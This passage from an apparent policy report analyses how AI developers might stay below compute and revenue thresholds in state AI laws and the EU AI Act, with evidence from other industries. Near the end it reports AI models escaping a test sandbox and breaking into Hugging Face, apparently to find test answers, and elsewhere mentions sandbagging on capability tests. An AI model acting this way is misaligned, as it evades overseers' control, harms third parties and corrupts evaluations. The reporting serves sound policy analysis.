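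In the third arrangement, Alder sells its finished model to Garnet, which offers it to millions of customers under its own brand. Handing the model to Garnet counts as deployment, so Alder must publish the seven-item transparency report. Garnet has the customers and the $10 billion but has not trained any model, so no one has to write a safety framework for this one. Alder might also argue that it no longer has to report incidents, because that duty covers "its" frontier models.

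If Garnet then fine-tunes the model, a state might count Alder's training run towards Garnet's total, as with Elmgate. But California and New York also require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power, and Garnet used very little. Illinois's law omits those words, so Illinois has a somewhat stronger case for treating Garnet as a developer.

Under the same wording, companies could stay below the threshold by dividing a training run. Suppose Alder trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and sells it to Hollis, which trains it with another 7 × 10^25. The model has taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used more than 10^26. If the companies planned this together, New York and Illinois could call them a group acting in concert. If Hollis instead downloaded an open-weight model and continued training it, there would be no joint plan.

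In Europe, either Garnet or Alder would have the full duties as the model's provider, depending on whether Garnet had commissioned the model.

### Getting the same ability with less training

A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by training more efficiently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects experiments on techniques that reduce training compute without making the model less capable. The paper covers the EU Act and a US federal order that President Trump has since revoked, but the state laws use the same 10^26 figure as that order.

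The best-known technique is distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the answers of a large "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos group it with other ways of reusing a trained model, such as expansion, in which the developer trains a small model, adds untrained parameters and continues training. The expanded model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. A developer can also leave training unchanged and have the model do more computation for each answer, for instance by working through a problem at length or making many attempts.

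For a model that would normally take 2 × 10^26 operations, their estimates imply these totals:

| Technique | Estimated saving in training | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 2 × 10^26 |
| Expansion | 20–76% | Between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Reuse, including distillation | Up to about tenfold | As little as 2 × 10^25 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | About a hundredfold | About 2 × 10^24 |

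Suppose Garnet has never trained a frontier model and wants one with this level of ability. It distils another company's open-weight model. Garnet plans to use 60% less compute, the reduction Pistillo and Villalobos report from a comparison of distilled and ordinary models with equal performance. It then needs 8 × 10^25 operations, so it has no duties under any of the three state laws. If it had trained the model in the ordinary way, it would have been a large frontier developer.

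At the chip prices used earlier, ordinary training would cost about $280 million and the distilled model about $112 million, so Garnet would save $168 million even if no AI law existed. Because companies have this commercial reason to use distillation, its use alone is almost no evidence of whether a company wanted to avoid regulation. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Wachter's objection that the compute threshold encourages providers to get below it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

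A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only the student. This works less well under the state laws, because training the teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. The student isn't a frontier model, however, so the company wouldn't need a transparency report for the product that customers use. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the tactic's success depends on how thoroughly regulators check for unreleased models.

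### How reliable are the savings estimates?

The tenfold figure is better read as the upper range of compute savings than as typical. One distilled model in the collection took 50 times less compute than its teacher, but the saving was 60%, or two and a half times, in the comparison at equal performance. Some of the other figures compare the student's size with the teacher's. A student a tenth of the size represents a tenfold saving only if it is as capable as its teacher, which is often not the case.

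The top of the range for expansion, a 76% saving, is also doubtful for language models. It came from an image model, and the best result for a language model in the same experiment was about 60%. These models were all tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that most of the experiments weren't designed to measure savings in compute.

Newer models support the general claim but don't confirm the numbers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, discusses OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The small model o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think OpenAI's mini models probably didn't use more than 10^26 operations in training. But OpenAI hasn't published their training compute, so the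 comparison can't show whether the saving was twofold or tenfold. It also covers only mathematics and coding, where Pistillo and Villalobos expect extra computation per answer to help most.

One of Pistillo and Villalobos's reservations was that developers might find heavy computation per answer too expensive to offer widely. Reasoning models weaken that reservation, because practically every frontier company had adopted the approach by July 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan.

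The growth of later training stages also makes the rules harder to avoid. Developers used to devote about 99% of their training compute to the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later stages, such as reinforcement learning, took up 10–20% of the total, and they expected that share to grow. The state laws count those stages, so a model that seems comfortably below the threshold after its first stage may cross it later.

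### Counting more of the compute

The simplest remedy is to count all the compute that went into a model. The EU Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the Act's preamble lists pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that generated the data (the teacher), although this accounts for more of what the model trained on that data (the student) gains.

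Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to deal with reused models. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Garnet's distilled model would be well above the lower threshold.

Both rules could cover too much. Six people built Orca, one of the distilled models in the collection. Under the teacher rule, a start-up the size of Brook could take on a frontier developer's duties just by training a small model on answers from Alder's large one. New York's deleted distillation clause avoided this with its $5 million minimum.

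The lower threshold has a different problem, because it assumes every developer gets the maximum saving. If a developer distils a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and saves 60%, the model is about as capable as one that took 5 × 10^25 operations. That is half the ordinary threshold, but the rule would still cover the model. A regulator would also have to know how the developer trained the model, which is hard to establish from outside.

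Counting the computation behind each answer is even harder. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting this extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the model's training total. But customers often choose how long a model runs on a problem, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. A regulator would also have to monitor hundreds of models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

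Even the ordinary count of training operations is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count part of a run twice if the run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether a model that keeps learning from its users is still in training. If a frontier model designs a more efficient successor that takes only 5 × 10^25 operations to train, counting only those operations leaves out the first model's contribution, which there is no obvious way to measure. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in Illinois and exempt in California. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy*, developers who spread training across many separate devices may have a reasonable excuse for not knowing the total.

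### Stronger affiliate rules

States could make spin-offs less attractive by defining control to include contractual power and by counting the revenue of recent parent companies. New York might be able to do part of this without new legislation, because its act lets the state's oversight office issue rules to implement it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

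Ball and Ramakrishnan list several tools that courts already have against companies that use corporate structures to evade the rules. One is "veil piercing", in which a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owners. Labour law also has a test for treating closely integrated businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier of AI development.

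This is convincing for a sham split, in which Garnet and Hollis share managers, staff and computers. It doesn't help much with a minority investment, because the companies really are separate. California's act does require courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the legislature wants the definition of a large frontier developer to apply to "well-resourced" ones. The state could use both points to argue for a broad meaning of control, but they wouldn't let a court count an investment as revenue.

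### Designation and capability tests

The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, which is the most direct way to deal with more efficient training. For example, it could designate a dangerous model that Alder had distilled with 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms improve. None of the three US state laws gives a regulator any of these powers.

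Designating a model below the threshold takes staff and technical skill, though. The developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, as it would above the threshold, so the Commission has to find the model, gather evidence and make the case for designation itself. Alder has little reason to volunteer the information.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, however its developer trained it. Garnet would gain nothing from distillation, a spin-off or a sale if the duties depended only on what the model could do. But researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous enough to trigger the duties and how to measure them. Some abilities may appear during training, before anyone has tested the model.

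The larger problem with using capability tests to decide which companies a law covers is that the developer usually runs the tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a bad result brings new duties, companies have an incentive not to investigate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* adds that a developer could choose benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable. A developer could also make its model deliberately underperform on a test. Independent testers would reduce these problems, but only if the law gave them access before anyone knew whether the developer had any duties. Capability tests therefore work better as a duty for companies the law already covers.

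### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and the safety of each depends on how the whole firm operates. By contrast, a drugmaker doesn't usually do anything that makes a medicine more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

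Company-based rules could also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A lab might lose an important algorithm to a foreign government, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security. It might run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system, each far below the compute threshold.

The spending test handles some of the earlier cases well. If Hollis spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, the law covers it regardless of who owns its shares. The same is true of a lab funded by a minority investor. Distillation doesn't exempt a company whose total spending is still above the threshold.

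Other companies would still fall outside the rules. If Alder spends $280 million on its training run and $400 million on everything else, its total of $680 million is below the $1 billion limit. Garnet could buy Alder's finished model and spend nothing on development. It could also distil a model for $112 million and have no duties, unless its other AI projects took its total past $1 billion. A lower limit would cover more of these companies, but also more start-ups.

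A spending test also creates accounting problems. A company could divide its research among several subsidiaries, so the law would still need good rules for affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for regulating those models.

A law could combine company and model tests, and how it combines them matters a great deal. The FRONTIER Act would impose its heavier duties only on developers that have both a model trained with 10^26 operations and high spending, so a developer could avoid those duties by failing either test. A company that spent $5 billion a year but kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under the bill. A law that applied to developers meeting either test would be much harder to avoid, but it would also cover companies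 that spend heavily on AI without building anything dangerous, so it would need a way to exempt them.

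## Size thresholds in other industries: what firms did

Labour, securities and environmental laws also use size thresholds, and economists have repeatedly found more firms than expected just below them. The firms that responded were mostly those that would otherwise have been no more than about 25% above the threshold, and many changed the number that the law counts without changing much about the business. There is little evidence that firms split into several companies, which is the response most like spinning off an AI lab.

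### How bunching estimation works

Without a threshold, the number of firms usually changes gradually with size. Researchers fit a smooth curve to the firms well away from the threshold and extend it across the sizes near the threshold to estimate how many firms there would have been without the rule. Bunching is the excess of actual firms over the curve just below the threshold. There should be a matching gap above the threshold, because the extra firms would otherwise have been there.

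Suppose a law applies to companies with $500 million or more in revenue, and the curve predicts 20 companies in every $10 million band:

| Revenue | Expected companies | Actual companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $470–480 million | 20 | 24 |
| $480–490 million | 20 | 28 |
| $490–500 million | 20 | 38 |
| $500–510 million | 20 | 5 |
| $510–520 million | 20 | 10 |
| $520–530 million | 20 | 15 |

The three bands below the line contain 90 companies instead of 60, an excess of 30. The three bands above it are 30 short. The usual formula turns the excess into an amount of revenue:

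Reduction in size ≈ (excess firms ÷ expected firms per band) × width of a band

Here that is (30 ÷ 20) × $10 million, or $15 million. The excess would be the same if every company that would have earned between $500 million and $515 million had stayed below $500 million. The actual gap extends above $515 million because some companies near the threshold didn't respond and others gave up more revenue to stay below it.

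The method relies on what firms did, so it avoids the risk that firms exaggerate their compliance costs in surveys. But it doesn't measure those costs directly. Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, points out that a small excess of firms just below the threshold could mean either that the rule is cheap to follow or that staying below it is expensive.

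### Growing less, splitting up or misreporting

An excess below the line also doesn't show how firms got there. With a threshold of 50 employees, three different responses could produce it:

| Response | Example | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing less | A firm stops hiring at 49 | Payroll records also show 49 |
| Splitting up | A firm with 98 employees becomes two firms with 49 each | Ownership records show a common owner |
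| Misreporting | A firm with 52 employees declares 49 | Payroll records show 52 |

Of the ways a firm can stay under a size threshold, only splitting up is restructuring, and looking for bunching just below the threshold is a poor way to detect it. When a firm with 60 employees splits into two firms of 30, the number of firms with 49 employees doesn't change, so a study could find no excess just below a threshold of 50 even if many firms had split.

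### French firms at 50 employees

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the sizes firms declared in their tax returns between 1995 and 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. They found too many firms with 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to about 58. Above that range, there were still fewer firms than the pattern among smaller firms predicted. From this they estimated that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

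The researchers thought firms mainly responded by growing less. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% at 47 employees and 2% at 52. They also tested whether firms had split into smaller companies to stay below 50. Firms that didn't belong to any group showed the same break in the size distribution at 50, so splitting couldn't explain all of it. Nor was there a surge of new firms with 45 to 49 employees. But the break became weaker when the researchers added together the subsidiaries of each group, which may mean that some groups had restructured.

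Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with at least ten employees.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, reached the opposite conclusion. When they used payroll records to recalculate the same headcount that firms give in their tax returns, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. Honest mistakes wouldn't lead firms of different sizes to report the same 49 employees.

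The false figure had few consequences for firms because it didn't affect their taxes, and labour law used a different count. That count was hard to calculate, and firms didn't have to declare it. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, explain that workers and outside unions couldn't get the details needed to calculate it. In practice, people relied on the figure from the tax return. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passed 49, but showed practically no jump when the real workforce reached 50.

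The payroll comparison is better evidence about the spike than the threat of fines because it tests directly for misreporting. Misreporting could also explain some of the apparent adjustments at other firms. Garicano and colleagues found that annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6% just below the threshold. A firm with 51 employees that declares 49 would seem to have 4% more hours per worker if the calculation used the declared headcount. The teams still disagree about the payroll data, in which Garicano and colleagues see a fainter break.

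The disagreement affects estimates of how much harm a threshold does. If firms stop growing, the economy loses jobs and output, but if they only misreport their size, the main loss is to employees who should have had a works council. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as similar firms that didn't.

### US listed companies at $75 million

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, requires managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly delayed these duties for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

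Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared 806 exempt companies with 485 that had to comply, before and after the act. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings in the second quarter, at the end of which the float is measured. Companies further from the threshold did less of this. Gao and colleagues explain that companies had a strong reason not to cross the threshold even once, because a company that had done so could at first become exempt again only if its float and revenue both fell below $25 million for two years running.

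Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, agree about the payouts and the bad news but not about investment. They compared companies just below and just above three float thresholds, in years with and without the rules. Companies below a threshold replaced shares with debt, but their investment, total assets and insider ownership didn't change significantly. Spinning off half the business would have reduced a company's assets, so this result is also evidence that companies didn't split. Their comparison is closer because the companies were nearly the same size, but it can't rule out a small drop in investment.

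Estimates of how far companies went to keep their float below $75 million differ widely. Dharmapala counted companies in bands of $1 million and found 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 predicted. Dividing 151 by the roughly 125 expected in each band gives 1.2 bands, so companies reduced their float by up to about $1.2 million. Nearly all of the excess came before 2010.

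Ewens and colleagues estimate that the company that found it only just worth staying below the threshold reduced its size by almost $20 million. They used a method for small, noisy samples, which adds up the excess in the cumulative count of companies over the expected count. If A is the area of that excess on a graph and f is the expected density at the threshold, the reduction in size is √(2A ÷ f). They included only companies that had been exempt the year before and corrected for those that couldn't respond. Dharmapala also included companies that had already crossed the threshold and had less to gain from shrinking. An average over all companies is bound to be smaller than the largest reduction any of them would make, so the estimates conflict less than they seem to, but they show how much the answer depends on the sample and method.

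Ewens and colleagues estimated that the rules cost a company at the $75 million threshold about $122,000 a year. This is only a rough guide, because the published version of the paper, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), revised the cost figures.

Companies could also reclassify their shareholders. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Feng Gao of 716 companies, in which those facing higher compliance costs counted more shares as belonging to "affiliates" and so reported a lower float. The securities rules define an affiliate by control, in nearly the same words as the state AI laws. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, to count fewer affiliates, because their revenue counts towards the threshold. But the Gao study shows that companies use the discretion they have in interpreting "control".

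The exemption also had a cost for people outside management. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, while misreporting of internal controls led to losses of $719 million. Managers still had to assess their own controls, but no one else had to check them in the auditor's place. The Illinois audit rule for AI developers leaves a similar gap for companies below its revenue threshold.

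### Farms and factories that plan their size

The closest parallels to a planned training run come from environmental law, where owners often choose a size before they build. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, examined US livestock farms near the sizes at which federal and state pollution rules begin to apply. They found avoidance mainly among new farms that opened just below the threshold. Owners who opened two medium-sized farms instead of one large one could produce the same pattern, so the finding doesn't show whether owners built smaller operations or split large ones.

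US air pollution law applies size thresholds to a plant's "potential to emit", which depends on its design, its pollution controls and any limit on its operating hours. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) found an excess of plants just below the thresholds, in preliminary results covering 46,348 facilities in nine states. Plants near the thresholds emitted only about a fifth of their potential. A plant that emits 24 tons a year and has a potential of 120 tons could therefore escape the stricter rules by accepting a limit on its hours that reduces its potential to 99 tons. The limit is real, so the plant isn't misreporting, but it can still emit 24 tons.

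Sneeringer and Key note in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* that a threshold can cover most of an industry even if some firms avoid it, when a few large operations account for most production. This is more reassuring for farms than for AI, because a rule that covers most of the animals covers most of the manure, while one exempt model could cause a catastrophe even if the law covered 95% of all training compute.

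### What carries over to AI

The studies make it likely that some AI developers near a threshold will try to stay below it. They don't show how many will, because AI developers face different trade-offs from the firms studied. An AI developer might give up far more by staying small than a listed company does by borrowing money to buy back shares.

They also suggest that most of the response will come from companies close to the line. In the French study, the factory study and the three thresholds that Ewens and colleagues examined, the affected range ended between 8% and 26% above the line. Under the $500 million revenue test in the state AI laws, that would include companies expecting revenue of up to about $630 million. A lab whose revenue doubles every year has only about a one in three chance of recording an annual total between $500 million and $630 million. It could instead go from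 $400 million to $800 million, in which case it would have to turn away $300 million in sales to put off its duties for another year.

A lab expecting $510 million in revenue could stay under the threshold by delaying a $15 million contract from December to January. The delay resembles releasing bad news just before float is measured, but it is harder to repeat because the AI laws count a full year's revenue instead of the share price on one day. Ewens and colleagues also consider gross revenue much harder to manipulate than float. Exceeding the threshold once also matters less than it did for listed companies, because the revenue test resets every year.

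Bunching is more likely at the compute threshold than at the revenue threshold because compute is easier to control. A developer chooses roughly how much to use before training starts, just as a farmer chooses the size of a barn. Suppose Alder plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 9.5 × 10^25. At the chip prices used earlier, it saves about $35 million, avoids every duty under the state laws and gets a slightly weaker model. But a lab that wants a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have to give up four-fifths of its compute to stay below the threshold, so it will probably accept the duties.

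California's compute test also relies on self-reporting, so compute totals could be under-reported as the French figures were. French firms under-reported a figure that was public and that officials could have compared with payroll records. AI developers don't have to publish their compute totals, which are easier to get wrong, deliberately or otherwise, and there is no routine record to compare them with.

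### Why bunching may be undetectable in AI

Ewens and colleagues treat a few thousand listed companies as a small sample, and far fewer AI models are near the compute thresholds. If two models a year would be expected to use between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations without the laws, chance alone would still produce four or more about one year in seven. Dharmapala found an excess of only 13%, but with more than a thousand expected observations, it was far too large to be chance. To detect a 13% excess among AI models, researchers would need about 220 expected models just below the threshold, roughly the number projected to be above 10^26 operations in 2030.

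Errors in the data would hide the pattern even in a larger sample. Garicano and colleagues show that if measured sizes are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the effect of a threshold is almost impossible to see on a graph. Outside estimates of training compute can easily be that far off. Developers may also aim well below the threshold in case later fine-tuning takes them over it, which would spread the excess across a wide range.

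Assuming a smooth curve is also a problem, because training runs might cluster at certain sizes even without a law, since developers buy chips in large blocks and set round budgets. Models from before the laws are a poor comparison because compute grows quickly from year to year.

A convincing test would need records that regulators mostly don't collect:

- The planned and actual compute of every large training run, including those well below the threshold. Notifications to the EU leave out the companies that stayed below its threshold.
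- Chip-hours, electricity use or cloud bills, which could serve the same purpose as payroll records in France.
- Dated records of ownership, investments and transfers of models, to distinguish splitting from growing less.
- Monthly revenue, to find sales that companies moved from one year to the next.

Researchers could then compare the EU threshold of 10^25 operations with the American one of 10^26. If the laws cause bunching, models for the European market should bunch below 10^25, while models sold only in the United States should not. Researchers could also check for an excess of models at sizes where no law applies, as Ewens and colleagues did for listed companies.

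With so few developers and models, the internal records of one training run could be better evidence of avoidance than any of these statistics. They might show, for example, that a lab planned to use 1.3 × 10^26 operations and reduced the run to 9.5 × 10^25 after its lawyers explained the threshold.

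## How AI companies have behaved so far

Companies have decided for themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them, kept models out of Europe, argued about what their own safety promises mean and challenged laws in court. The best-studied case involves employers that use hiring software in New York City. There seems to be no public evidence so far that an AI developer has shrunk a training run, split itself up or relocated to escape a safety law.

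### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to choose among applicants. They must commission a yearly independent audit of it for racial and gender bias, post the results and tell applicants about the software. The law does not regulate frontier models, but each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, much as an AI developer decides whether it has passed 10^26 operations.

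The city's rules cover software if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer cuts the score to 30% and raises one interview to 40%, the law no longer applies, even though the software hasn't changed.

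For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
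| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, may not have heard of the law, may have concluded that its software is out of scope, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have put the report somewhere hard to find, notified applicants by email, or kept a bad result private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it gives little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

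Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were surely right. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. This is the clearest change of behaviour in the study. It is hard to call it avoidance, since applicants in the city no longer faced unaudited software, though applicants in other cities didn't benefit.

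The published audits give more reason for suspicion. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If software advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 can attract a discrimination investigation, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. The software may be that fair, or the measurements may be wrong. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Those clients broke the law, but their choice may have been rational, because a bad audit could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination case.

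Official enforcement didn't settle which explanation was right. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one. These may not all be violations, but the agency missed 16 of them, so its low count is weak evidence that employers complied. The agency has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

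### Models that developers call open source

Developers also classify themselves when they call a model open source. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse scored more than 45 text and image systems on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, licence and documentation. Many systems that their developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about the data they used. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse see this as a way to escape scientific and legal scrutiny. Developers may also have wanted to protect trade secrets, limit their exposure to copyright suits or benefit from a popular label.

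A model with a low score can still meet the EU's conditions for the open-source exemption, which don't require a developer to publish its training data. The licence matters more. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. The European Commission's guidelines list such a term as disqualifying, so Llama 4 probably doesn't qualify, even though Meta calls it open source.

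Meta has used that term since Llama 2 in July 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It was evidently aimed at large competitors and is unrelated to the exemption. The label alone gives Meta no legal relief. Smaller developers that wrongly believe they are exempt are harder to find, because nobody has to apply for the exemption. A developer that relies on it doesn't prepare the documents, and the Commission learns of this only if it asks.

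### Licences that leave out Europe

Some developers have withheld models from Europeans. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which process images as well as text, did not grant the usual rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Llama 4's licence did the same in 2025. Meta had blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

That more likely refers to data protection law than to the AI Act. In June 2024, shortly before announcing the exclusion, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were more than a year away. Tencent's licences for its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its data protection law closely resembles the EU's.

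Whatever the motive, a licence that clearly excludes the EU market can pass the provider's duties to a company that brings the model there anyway, as in the earlier example of Brook and Alder's large model. Meta's clause may not be clear enough to do this, because it lets people in the EU use products that contain the models. A company outside the EU could therefore sell them such a product without breaking the licence. Meta could then argue that it had excluded the market, and the Commission could reply that Meta had expected its models to arrive there.

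### Who signed the EU code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed all of it that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

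Refusing to sign the code doesn't release Meta from any duty. Meta has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission may ask it for more information than it asks of signatories. A company looking for an exemption would gain little by refusing so publicly.

xAI's choice fits its conduct in the United States. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Both decisions suggest that xAI objects to disclosing its data more than to safety rules. A lawsuit is also the opposite of quiet avoidance, because the company has to admit that the law would apply to it and let a judge decide whether the law is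 valid.

### The first dispute under SB 53

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides.

OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI released the model without them, which the group said breached SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

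OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that this model didn't have that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect measures and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, didn't consider the wording ambiguous.

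OpenAI says it did what it had promised, while the Midas Project says it broke the law, which would be evasion. Neither account involves an exemption, but the dispute shows a similar weakness, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. A company can narrow a duty this way without being near a revenue or compute threshold, and vague promises in a framework are harder to break than precise ones.

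The Midas Project couldn't take the question to court because only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face attack and the duty to report

The next, more serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, in an isolated environment with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to outside software libraries. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI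 realised that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had no duty to report any of this to the state.

OpenAI is far above every threshold in SB 53, so no size exemption helped it. The gap is in the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. KQED's claim that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is less certain. That exclusion belongs to the law's category for models that deceive their developer, and it covers only evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, so someone could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. But Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the hack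 below the reporting threshold.

OpenAI could have used the gap to stay silent, but it described the attack publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risk. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, or to bind competitors to disclosures it was already under pressure to make. Under any of these explanations, staying outside the law is unlikely to be its main aim.

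OpenAI's record on other incidents is worse. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's later lawsuit alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these numbers are right, more than 50 incidents stayed private. Some may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report incidents that caused no serious harm.

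The other developers are even harder to judge. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them, or kept them private. This is null compliance again, because without a duty to report, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. A law that doesn't penalise silence can also make companies that disclose incidents look more dangerous than those that don't.

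### California's lawsuit under older law

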